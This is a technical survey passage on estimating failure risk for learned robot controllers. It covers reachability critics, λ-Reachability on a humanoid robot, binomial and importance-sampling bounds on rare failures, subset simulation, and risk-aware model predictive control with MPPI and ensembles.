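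In an early test of these learning rules, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, trained critics on two classical control problems with known answers. In one, a particle must stay on a short stretch of line. In the other, a car moving at constant speed must reach a circle. All critics learned from the same random actions and had to judge states under the best possible controller. The discounted margin rule separated good states from bad ones almost perfectly on both problems. SQRL's rule, which bootstraps a signal of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, did reasonably well with the particle but not with the car. A third rule, which deliberately overestimates risk, did worse than SQRL's.

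The margin rule had an unfair advantage, as the paper acknowledges, because it received distances while the other two rules received only zeros and ones. The test is evidence for using distances when they are available, but it doesn't show whether to wait for outcomes, because it included no Monte-Carlo rule. Waiting wasn't really an option here, since the recorded outcomes came from random actions, not the controller being assessed.

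### Contraction without discounting

One way to get a single solution without shrinking distant dangers so much is to preserve the sign of the value but not its size. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) offers an optional discount that multiplies each future margin by $\gamma^t$ before taking the minimum. A negative margin stays negative however far away it is, so the doomed vehicle gets the right sign even with a factor of 0.9. But its value is only −5 millimetres, which a network could easily get wrong. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also aims for a contraction that leaves the set of safe states unchanged.

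A bounded horizon removes the need for a discount, because the estimate for the last step is known and the others follow from it. Lee and colleagues work backwards from the final time in slices. In each slice, a state's value is the smaller of its current margin and a weighted average of the state's known value in the later slice and a nearby state's unknown value in the current slice. The unknown value has a weight below 1, which makes the update a contraction. Lee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the undiscounted value as the time steps shrink. They also simulate a rollout from each training state and train on the lower of the simulated and bootstrapped values, so a state counts as safe only if both values are safe. Both the backward updates and the rollouts require a dynamics model.

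Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, bound the horizon by estimating the safety of one manoeuvre at a time. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. Its safety is the probability that every step until its end is safe:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbf{E}\left[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\bigl(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\bigr)\right]$$

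Here $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that the option ends in the next state. If no option lasts longer than N steps, the result of applying the recursion exactly N times doesn't depend on the initial guess, so the recursion can have only one solution. The critic learns this value from single steps, using hand-written safety rules for each step. The agent then multiplies its probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1.

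In a simulated city with random inertia, where the agent sometimes has to repeat its last move, this method led to 75% fewer violations than a shield that looked only one step ahead. With a critic trained in advance, the reduction was 98%. On a larger map, the version that learned during operation had 87% fewer violations than the same learner with options but no shield. The safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise, which helps a lot. The estimate covers only the time until the option ends, so a manoeuvre can get a safety of 1 and still end in a state that is likely to lead to a crash. Ascari and colleagues didn't try Monte-Carlo labels, although the options are so short that the wait for an outcome would be brief.

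### Mixing outcomes and estimates

An estimate can also use several recorded steps and then bootstrap, rather than using only one step or the whole run. In a variant of their line problem with 40 states, Cheng and Weare found the smallest error with a look-ahead of about 30 steps. Shorter look-aheads and Monte Carlo both did worse.

*CMP* (Cheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mixes the outcome with the next state's estimate to train a critic for a four-legged robot with an arm. The critic estimates the probability of staying safe forever, without a discount. Its training targets for a recorded run are calculated backwards from the end. The last target is 0 if the robot failed and 1 if time ran out. Every earlier target is 80% of the target after it plus 20% of the critic's own estimate for the next state. Suppose the critic gives every state a 90% chance of survival, and the robot then falls.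 One, two and three steps before the fall, the targets are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.44. Pure bootstrapping would have left the second and third at 0.9 for now, and pure Monte Carlo would have set all three to 0.

Relying more on recorded outcomes lets a failure affect the estimates for earlier states faster and depends less on a critic that may be wrong, but it adds noise from individual runs. It also changes what the critic measures. Cheng and colleagues want the probability of survival under the best future commands, but recorded outcomes reflect the commands the robot actually received, so longer look-aheads give lower estimates of survival.

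To check the critic, they showed 500 states to five people each and asked whether the robot could still be saved. When the critic's estimate was below 0.6, 97.7% of the votes were no, and when it was above 0.8, 97.6% were yes. Between those values, where a decision is hardest, only 39% were yes, so the critic may be too optimistic there. But human judgement is only a rough substitute for the true probability.

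### λ-Reachability

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, apply the same idea to the worst future safety margin. They describe all earlier work on this recursion as one-step, which isn't quite right, since *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* had already combined recorded stretches with a final estimate in 2023. What is new is how they choose the look-ahead and how they obtain a contraction. For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

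1. Pick a state from a recorded trajectory.
2. Draw a look-ahead of n steps at random, with probability $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. The average is 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 steps for λ = 0.99 and 2 steps for λ = 0.5.
3. Find the lowest recorded margin over these n steps.
4. With probability $\delta^n$, also look up the critic's estimate for the state at the end of the look-ahead, and use it if it is lower. Otherwise, ignore it.
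5. Train the critic to predict the result.

The random omission in step 4 replaces the discount. To see why it produces a contraction, take two critics and give them the same trajectory and the same n. The recorded margins are identical for both. If the algorithm ignores the final estimate, their targets are identical too. If it uses the estimate, the targets differ by no more than the critics do. On average, the difference therefore shrinks at least by the factor

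$$\mathbf{E}[\delta^n] = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}$$

With λ and δ both at 0.99, the contraction factor is about 0.5, compared with 0.99 for a one-step recursion with that discount, so the contraction is stronger. The bias is also smaller. For the vehicle that crosses the boundary after 50 steps, the one-step recursion gives +1.37 metres, while λ-Reachability gives about −0.4 metres, which has the right sign.

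Some bias remains even with perfect training, because ignoring the final estimate can only understate the danger, so the learned margin is never below the true one. Chen and colleagues prove that this difference disappears as λ approaches 1, for any δ. In practice, the look-ahead can't extend past the end of a recorded trajectory, and they also limit it to 200 steps.

They tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In simulation it walked on flat ground, walked on slopes and stairs, or tried to avoid balls thrown at it. The critics learned from 2,048 simulated robots that ran for 1,000 steps each, with a random disturbance at the start of every episode. For the tests on a real robot, Chen and colleagues trained critics in simulation and applied them to recordings in which people pushed the robot or threw balls at it. The table gives the percentage of states headed for a violation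 that each critic called safe:

| Critic (average look-ahead) | Flat, simulated | Rough, simulated | Balls, simulated | Balance, real | Balls, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 49.3 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 45.2 | 72.2 |
| λ = 0 (1 step) | 47.4 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 31.8 | 54.0 |
| λ = 0.5 (2 steps) | 31.9 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 18.8 | 48.4 |
| λ = 0.95 (20 steps) | 0.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 20.3 | 31.8 |
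| λ = 0.99 (100 steps) | 0.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Full-trajectory labels | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.9 | 23.2 |

The simulated results probably exaggerate the weakness of one-step learning. All critics initially predict that every state is very safe, and a one-step critic spreads information about each failure back only one state at a time. To keep training stable, it takes its next-state estimates from a slowly updated copy of itself. In simulation, this copy moved 5% of the way towards the current critic every 10 training steps, and training lasted only 2,000 steps. By a rough calculation, that is enough to spread the information back about ten states. Longer training would probably have narrowed the gap, but it would also have taken more computation.

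Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the share of missed states on flat ground from 0.2% to 7.8%, which is consistent with the direction of the bias.

On the real robot, the advantage of a long look-ahead disappeared in the balance task. The critic with an average look-ahead of two steps gave the earliest warnings of all the bootstrapped critics, covering 84% of the available time before a violation, compared with 81% for λ = 0.99 and 62% for the discounted one-step critic. The first difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that looking further ahead didn't help. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in the robot's own sensors made the distant future hard to predict. The long look-ahead was clearly better with the thrown balls, which flew smoothly and were tracked by a motion-capture system. Chen and colleagues recommend matching the average look-ahead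 to the usual time between the first sign of trouble and the failure.

The comparison with the discounted critic on the real robot isn't quite fair, because the λ critics' training loss had additional terms, including one that penalises a wrong sign. Without these terms, the λ = 0 critic and the discounted critic performed almost identically in simulation. They didn't on the real robot, so the row for λ = 0 is the better baseline there. Compared with λ = 0, a longer look-ahead still reduced missed states from 32% to 20% in the balance task and from 54% to 31% with the balls.

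### Why full-trajectory labels did so well

The critic with full-trajectory labels missed the fewest states in four of the five tests, and in the fifth it was about one point behind the best. It estimates the worst margin by plain Monte Carlo, without bootstrapping. Yet Chen and colleagues call it a "miracle baseline" and include it only for comparison.

Their simulated episodes suited Monte-Carlo estimation well. Each one began with a single disturbance and continued until the robot had either violated a limit or recovered, and they assumed that a recovered robot would stay safe. The recorded outcome was therefore almost exactly the infinite-horizon outcome that the critic is supposed to predict. With about two million recorded states, much of the randomness of individual runs also averaged out. In simulation, the test compared each critic's predictions with the same kind of labels that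 the Monte-Carlo critic had learned from.

A robot at work has no such episodes. Disturbances overlap, and it is hard to tell when the consequences of one have ended. If the log stops too early, a state that leads to a fall is labeled safe. Complete runs are also expensive to collect on real machines, and the critic can't learn from a run until it ends.

These objections are strongest for dangers that take a long time to develop. They seem to matter less for falls. In the experiment, limiting the look-ahead to 50 steps instead of 200 raised the share of states missed only from 0.21% to 0.22% on flat ground and from 6.2% to 7.5% with the balls. The robot runs at 50 control steps per second, so 50 steps take one second, and most logs continue for that long after any given state. Labels for failure within a fixed number of steps, such as those of Ju and colleagues, might therefore work about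 as well for these tasks without bootstrapping, but Chen and colleagues didn't test them.

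## How many trajectories does a reliable risk estimate need?

Chen and colleagues trained their humanoid critics on about two million simulated states, far more than most logs from real machines contain. With a smaller log, chance alone can make a risk estimate badly wrong. A short calculation gives the size of this error for a Monte-Carlo estimate.

Suppose that runs from a state fail with probability p. Each label Y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since Y² = Y, the variance of one label is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent labels divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and p, and dividing it by p gives the relative error:

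$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For p = 0.001 and a relative error of 10%, n must be 0.999/(0.001 × 0.1²), or about 100,000 episodes. Such a log contains about 100 failures. When p is small, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a log with four failures gives a relative error of about 50%, however many safe runs it contains.

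These are typical errors, and about a third of estimates miss by more. Getting within 10% in 95% of cases takes nearly four times as many runs. Separating a state with a 1% risk from one with a 2% risk by two standard errors takes about 1,200 runs from each state.

### When no run fails

In practice p is unknown, and the usual shortcut is to put the estimate into the formula. With no failures, this gives an estimate of 0 and a standard error of 0, which is absurd after ten runs. An exact binomial interval avoids the problem. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use its upper limit, which is the largest risk e at which k or fewer failures in n runs would still have a probability of at least β:

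$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}e^{j}(1-e)^{n-j} = \beta$$

A similar equation gives a lower limit. For the car that left the road in 6 of 200 runs, setting β = 0.025 at each end gives a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 6.4%.

With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, so (1 − e)ⁿ = β. For a one-sided confidence of 95%, β is 0.05 and e is very nearly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the risk could still be about 1%, because a system with that risk would get through 300 runs without failing one time in twenty.

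For the risk of a particular state, n includes only the runs that came near it. If 50 runs in a log of 10,000 did so and none failed, the upper limit on the risk is 5.8%, so an MPC controller with a tolerance of 1% couldn't rely on that state as the end of a plan.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives an example of how much data this can require. If one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of driving, the car's crash probability must be below 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 million miles without a crash. A car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a crash, and a 14% chance of driving 200 million.

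### Many labels, few observations

All these formulas assume independent labels, but the labels from one run are correlated. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, derive the effect of such correlation on an average, in their case an average of training gradients. The same algebra applies to labels. If N labels have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

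$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The "failure ever" labels within one run are identical, so their correlation ρ is 1, and a thousand labels from one crash carry only as much information as a single observation. Even with ρ = 0.1, they would carry only as much as about ten independent observations. Suppose that 200 runs of 500 steps each have a failure rate of 3%. Treating the 100,000 labels as independent gives a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, but the correct value is 1.2 percentage points.

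To avoid this mistake, an analyst should resample whole runs when calculating uncertainty, as He and colleagues do for their real robot. Each run should also go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a network can identify a crash in the test set because it was trained on neighbouring states from the same run.

CVaR has a similar problem because it discards most of the sample. With 200 runs, the mean of the worst 5% averages only ten runs. Suppose a run has a cost of 100 if it crashes, which happens 1% of the time, and a cost of 1 otherwise. The true CVaR is then 20.8. There is a 13% chance that 200 runs include no crash, which makes the estimate 1, and a 14% chance that they include four or more, which makes it at least 40.6. Averaging 100 runs instead of ten would take 2,000 runs in total.

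### Sharing and replaying data

A fitted function needs fewer runs per state because it combines the outcomes of similar states. If each of 20 neighbouring states has 50 independent runs without a failure, the upper limit for their average risk is 0.3%, compared with 5.8% for each state alone. The average is a good estimate for each state only if their risks are similar. If one state has a risk of 20% and the others have none, the average is 1%, and the function greatly underestimates the risk of the dangerous state. Bootstrapping can reduce the number of runs further under the conditions given by Cheng and Weare.

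Ju and colleagues replay rare failures more often in training, but this adds no new ones, so a dataset with ten crashes still has only ten distinct crashes to learn from.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a small classification task, in which points in ten special regions break the general rule. One network was trained on points from a single special region ten times as often, and the other on points from all ten. On the nine regions that only the second network was trained on, the first network was 45% accurate and the second 77%. The second network's ordinary examples were less varied, however, and its accuracy on ordinary points was 71%, compared with 92% for the first. This unsurprising result shows why a buffer should contain different kinds of failure.

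### Importance sampling

If an engineer can choose the conditions of a test, such as the wind or the starting position, there is a more powerful remedy. Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and counts each result less. Let P(z) be the normal probability of condition z, and q(z) its probability in the tests. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,Y_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{P(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

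A condition sampled ten times too often gets a weight of one tenth, so its expected contribution doesn't change. The estimate is unbiased for any q that gives every possible failure some chance.

Suppose a drone crashes only in strong gusts, which occur in 1% of flights, and 10% of those flights end in a crash. The total risk is 0.001, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 100,000 flights for a relative error of 10%. If half of the test flights have strong gusts, each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and about 1,900 flights are enough.

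Disturbances that change at every step are harder to handle. In Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, the weight of a whole run is a product over its steps:

$$W(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here d is the usual distribution of the disturbance x in state s, and q is its distribution in the tests. A factor of 2 at each of 20 steps multiplies to about a million, so a few runs can dominate the average.

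The same idea can adapt old logs to a new policy. The weight is then the product, over the steps of a trajectory, of the new policy's action probability divided by the old policy's. This works only if the old policy chose actions at random and sometimes took the ones the new policy prefers. The product can also grow very large over long runs.

### Learning from weaker agents

Choosing q well requires some idea of where failures occur, which is hard to get from an agent that rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that failed about once in 110,000 episodes after training for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a classifier trained on that agent's failures would have had almost no examples to learn from.

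Their solution was to use failures already recorded in the training log, since earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. They trained a network f(x, θ) to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition x and a description θ of the agent, such as how far its training had progressed. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar situations to its predecessors, only less often. Predictions that are too high by the same factor everywhere don't affect the estimate, because the factor cancels out.

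With f(x) as the prediction for the finished agent, the procedure is:

1. Draw a starting condition x from its normal distribution.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw another one without running the agent.
3. Run the agent from the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. After n runs, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √f over many new draws.

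The square root comes from minimising the variance when the outcome is still random for a given starting condition. Sampling in proportion to f itself would test mildly dangerous conditions too rarely, and the occasional failures from those conditions would have very large weights.

Uesato and colleagues tried this in two simulated domains. In the first, a car drove on randomly generated race tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the second, a humanoid with 21 controllable joint movements started from a random standing pose and failed if it fell. They also used the predictor to search for a single failure, by drawing 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions and testing the one with the highest predicted risk. The search figures below are medians over five agents:

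| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the risk, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the risk, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The savings are much smaller for risk estimation, about 15-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to cover all kinds of failure, while a search for failures can stop at the first one. The accuracy standard is also loose, since the estimate only had to be within a factor of three of the truth with 95% probability, which plain Monte Carlo achieves with about five expected failures. The figures exclude the earlier training episodes, which had already been saved here but would otherwise take considerable resources to collect.

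The predictor's estimates were accurate enough to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed under plain Monte Carlo, so it couldn't rank them. Using the predictor's estimates instead led to the choice of a version that was more than three times as reliable.

### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Suppose the predictor gives one kind of failure a probability of 0.09 and another, equally common kind 10⁻⁶. The procedure accepts starting conditions of the first kind 30% of the time and of the second kind 0.1% of the time. Most evaluations will contain no failure of the second kind, so their estimates will be about half the true risk. If one does occur, its weight is 300 times that of a failure of the first kind, which makes the estimate far too high. The estimate is unbiased, but an engineer usually has only one evaluation.

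Delecki and colleagues observed this when they estimated the probability that a controlled pendulum falls over, which it can do to the left or to the right. One of the methods used the same distribution of disturbances in every state, and it learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points over ten repetitions, so repeating the test wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

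Uesato and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in their tests, where the estimates approached reference values from 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Nobody could perform such a check on a real machine. As a safeguard, they suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside the guided tests and using its result if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as many runs as plain Monte Carlo alone.

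Dietrich and colleagues build a similar safeguard into the sampling. They draw a share α of their tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, a kind of failure they overlooked still occurs at least half as often as in plain sampling, and each occurrence counts at most double. The limit on the weights also lets them calculate a valid upper bound on the risk from a finite number of tests.

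The benefit of importance sampling depends on how well the zone matches the failures. For a simulated quadrotor with a true risk of about 1.37%, importance sampling with a million tests gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the binomial formula. This removed most of the excess over the true risk, but few engineers would need the extra precision. In a simulated cruise-control problem, where the failures lay in a small region that the method had identified well, its bound approached the true risk much faster than the binomial bound.

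A control variate avoids large weights. It keeps the normal test conditions and uses a classifier only to correct for an unlucky draw. If the tests happened to include too many conditions that the classifier labels dangerous, the correction lowers the estimate. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) notes that the result is unbiased for any classifier. However, failures remain as rare in the tests as in normal operation.

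### Recent results

Delecki and colleagues' own method learns a separate distribution of disturbances for each state. It starts with the normal distribution and repeatedly adjusts it towards runs that fail or nearly fail. The table gives the average relative error, ignoring its sign, after 50,000 simulated runs:

| System | True failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Same disturbances in every state | State-dependent disturbances |
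|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Plain Monte Carlo would need about nine million runs to match the new method's 6% error on the pendulum. The "true" probabilities used to measure that error are also estimates, from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain only about 200 failures, which gives a relative error of about 7%, so this comparison can't measure an error as small as the new method's.

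He et al. applied importance sampling to learned robot policies. For a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2, they estimated a failure rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ from about 120,000 weighted runs. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures at that rate. The estimated rate fell to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ after six rounds of training on scenarios that a risk network selected, with a switch between the old policy and a specialist policy.

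They also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved one (1.3% to 6.6%). The uneven weights reduce the effective sample size to 12.4 by the usual formula, (ΣW)²/ΣW², yet the interval for the original policy is about as narrow as 140 ordinary trials would give. Both figures can be right if most failures had small weights, because the formula measures the precision of a general average. But the interval comes from resampling the 50 trials, so it can't account for a kind of failure that none of them contained.

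The same risk network was used to select the training scenarios, to decide when to use the specialist and to choose the test conditions. A failure it misses is therefore likely to go uncorrected in training and to appear rarely in the test. Including some uniformly chosen scenarios, as He and colleagues do, reduces this danger.

### Splitting a failure into stages

Another approach is to express a rare event as a series of more common ones. If every failure has to pass through the events F₁, F₂ and so on up to the failure F_L itself, then

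$$P(F_L) = P(F_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{L} P(F_k\mid F_{k-1})$$

Subset simulation chooses the stages automatically. It simulates, for example, 1,000 runs and keeps the 10% that came closest to failure. It then varies these to generate another 1,000 runs that are at least as close to failure, keeps the closest 10% again, and continues until the runs actually fail. Five stages with a probability of 0.1 each reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵. If the stages were independent, 5,000 runs would give a relative error of about 21%. Plain Monte Carlo needs 2.2 million runs for the same error. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the number of runs needed for an event with probability p grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p.

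The method needs a measure of how close a safe run came to failure, such as the smallest safety margin. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method because they had only a yes-or-no signal. The runs also aren't independent, because each stage starts from runs kept from the previous one. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the runs can get trapped around one kind of failure and miss the others, as happens with a poor choice of q in importance sampling. On a real machine, restarting from a near-crash hundreds of times is rarely possible.

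*A Risk Analysis Framework for Real-Time Control Systems* (Bisgaard, Hewing and Domahidi, 2021) uses stages to test MPC software itself. An MPC controller must solve its optimisation problem before the next action is due, and sometimes the solver finds no acceptable plan. When there is time for a second attempt from a slightly different state, the controller fails only if both attempts fail.

For a simulated quadrotor, the solver failed from 351 of 300 million random starting states, a rate of 1.17 × 10⁻⁶. Exploring the states around these failures showed that a second attempt failed with a probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 45 times the rate for a first attempt. Squaring the first rate would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk of both attempts failing. The product of the two rates is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so plain Monte Carlo would need about 16 billion pairs of attempts to see one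 double failure.

Bisgaard and colleagues give an upper bound of 1.16 × 10⁻¹⁰ at a very high confidence level. The variance they print for the second rate doesn't match its interval, and using that variance would raise the bound to about 10⁻⁹. The choice of random states creates a larger uncertainty, because they were drawn uniformly from a huge range, with positions and speeds of up to 50 in every direction, and not from actual flights. If states that are difficult for the solver are more common in flight than in this range, the real failure rate is higher, and drawing more samples from the same range would not reveal it.

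## How does the controller estimate the risk of a plan by simulation?

An MPC controller simulates its candidate plans with a dynamics model trained on past experience. Each recorded step is a training example that pairs a state and an action with the state that followed. The example doesn't depend on how the run ended, so even a log without any failures can train the model.

To estimate risk, the model has to predict a range of possible next states. A common choice is a neural network that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each variable of the next state. If the recorded value is y, the training loss is, up to a constant,

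$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

The first term is large when the network makes a big error with a small σ, and the second keeps the network from always predicting a large σ. The controller then estimates the risk of a plan as follows:

1. Start B rollouts from the current state.
2. At each step, apply the plan's next action in every rollout and draw each next state at random from the model's prediction.
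3. Count a rollout as failed if it enters a failure state at any of the H steps.
4. Divide the number of failed rollouts by B.

The controller can reject every plan whose estimated risk exceeds a tolerance δ, which is a chance constraint checked by simulation. This may rule out every plan, so the controller needs a fallback. It can also add a penalty for estimated risk to the objective it minimizes. This always leaves a plan to choose, but the controller may choose a risky one if its reward is large enough.

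These estimates have the same sampling error as estimates from real runs. By the rule of three, showing that each of 500 plans has a risk below 1% would take about 150,000 rollouts per control step, even if no rollout failed. Choosing the best of many noisy estimates also favours plans whose risk was underestimated by chance.

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, need fewer rollouts because they fit a normal distribution to the simulated states at each time step. They calculate the probability of being in a forbidden region from that distribution, and penalise each step at which it exceeds δ. This can hide rare events. Suppose a gust pushes 2% of the rollouts sideways by 1 metre, into a wall 0.9 metres away, and the rest stay on course. The fitted distribution has a standard deviation of 0.14 metres, so the wall is more than six standard deviations from the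 mean and the estimated risk is practically zero. The limit also applies to each step separately, so the risk of a whole plan can be much higher than δ. Thirty steps with a risk of just under 1% each can add up to almost 30%.

### Two ways to search for a plan

Random shooting wastes most of its samples on bad plans. The cross-entropy method concentrates them where earlier samples did well:

1. Start with a normal distribution over action sequences, usually centred on the previous plan shifted by one step.
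2. Draw N sequences and simulate each one to estimate its cost and risk.
3. Keep the k best sequences.
4. Refit the mean and variance of the distribution to these k sequences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then execute the first action of the best sequence or of the mean.

In one of their tasks, Vlastelica and colleagues drew 128 sequences, kept 10 and repeated this three times.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses all the samples but gives the better ones more weight:

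1. Draw M random variations $u^1,\dots,u^M$ of the current plan.
2. Simulate each one and add up its cost $S_m$, including any penalty for risk.
3. Give it the weight $w_m = e^{-S_m/\lambda}$.
4. Replace the plan with the weighted average of the variations, and execute its first action.

$$u^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,u^m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

The number λ is called the temperature. With λ = 1, three plans with costs of 1, 2 and 5 get 72%, 27% and 1% of the weight. A lower temperature would shift more weight to the plan with the lowest cost.

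Averaging plans is risky when several are good. If half the weight is on passing a tree on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into the tree. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, note that MPPI has known problems with multiple optima, and they assume a single best plan in their convergence proofs. The mean in the cross-entropy method can fail in the same way, but executing the best sampled sequence avoids this.

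### The bias of a normalised average

The importance sampling estimate of a failure probability in the previous section was unbiased because its weights were exact. MPPI's weights are inexact because, as *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) explains, their normalising constant is an unknown integral, which the controller estimates from the same samples. The new plan is therefore a ratio of two random averages, which is generally biased.

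With a single sample, the weight cancels and the new plan is that sample, however bad it is, so the plan doesn't improve on average. Suppose instead that a variation changes an action by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the weights are 3 and 1 respectively. With infinitely many samples, the average change is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Its expected value is only 0.25 with two samples and 0.46 with ten.

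In general, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the random error only in proportion to 1/√N. The squared bias therefore becomes negligible next to the variance as the number of samples grows (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024, *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function*). With 1,000 samples, the example has a bias of about 0.0004 and a typical random error of 0.024. This bias affects the chosen action but not the estimated risk of any particular plan, which is still a plain average over its rollouts.

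The temperature causes another error, which more samples can't remove. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, derive it for linear systems with quadratic costs. For a single action whose cost is H times the squared distance from the best action, and for variations with standard deviation σ, one update leaves this share of the distance:

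$$\frac{1}{1 + 2H\sigma^2/\lambda}$$

With H = σ = 1, one third of the error remains at λ = 1, and 5% remains at λ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature λ reduces this error, but a few samples then dominate the average, so the controller generally needs more samples.

### Noise in the world and ignorance of the model

Rollouts of the same plan can differ because the world is random, as with gusts of wind, or because the model's predictions are uncertain in situations that rarely appear in the log. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and more data reduces only the second.

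A single network's σ describes the noise in its training data, and it can be far too small in unfamiliar states. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of networks, each on a different random resample of the log. Their predictions tend to agree where there was plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains that this disagreement indicates a lack of data, whereas a large variance predicted by the individual networks indicates noise. The 2018 method PETS, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined such an ensemble with sampled rollouts, and later planners build on it.

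Running several rollouts per network helps separate risk that comes from noise from risk that comes from uncertainty about which network is right. Suppose there are five networks with 20 rollouts each. For plan A, every network predicts 2 failures. For plan B, four networks predict none and the fifth predicts 10. Both plans have an average risk of 10%, but plan A's risk comes from noise that all the networks predict, while plan B is either quite safe or very dangerous, depending on which network is right. A cautious planner would use the highest estimate from any network, which is 10% for A and 50% for B. A planner collecting data in a harmless simulator might choose B, because trying it would show which network is right.

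This works only if each rollout keeps the same network throughout. Vlastelica and colleagues draw a new network at every step, as PETS does, which can hide a persistent error. Suppose one of five networks predicts a sideways drift of 1 cm per step, the others predict none, and a wall is 20 cm away. Over 30 steps, one fifth of the rollouts hit the wall if each keeps its network. If the networks change at every step, each rollout drifts by about 6 cm and practically none hit the wall.

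Vlastelica and colleagues measure disagreement separately, by simulating the plan once more using mean predictions and comparing the networks' outputs at each step. They measure noise as the average variance that the networks predict. Their planner adds a penalty for noise, subtracts a bonus for disagreement and applies the violation penalty regardless of where the uncertainty comes from. They tested it with the cross-entropy method in four simulated tasks and compared it with a planner that only minimised the average cost over rollouts, as PETS does.

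In the first task, a cube had to cross lava over one of three bridges. The shortest was exposed to sudden strong winds. The average-cost planner reached the other side in only 58% of 50 runs, because it sometimes chose the windy bridge. Penalising noise, with the same learned model, raised this to as much as 96%, although a very large penalty made the cube move too slowly. Without the bonus for disagreement during training, the cube settled on one route and collected little data about the rest of the map.

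On a real machine, that bonus would be dangerous because it leads the machine into unfamiliar states, where the violation penalty relies on a model with little data.

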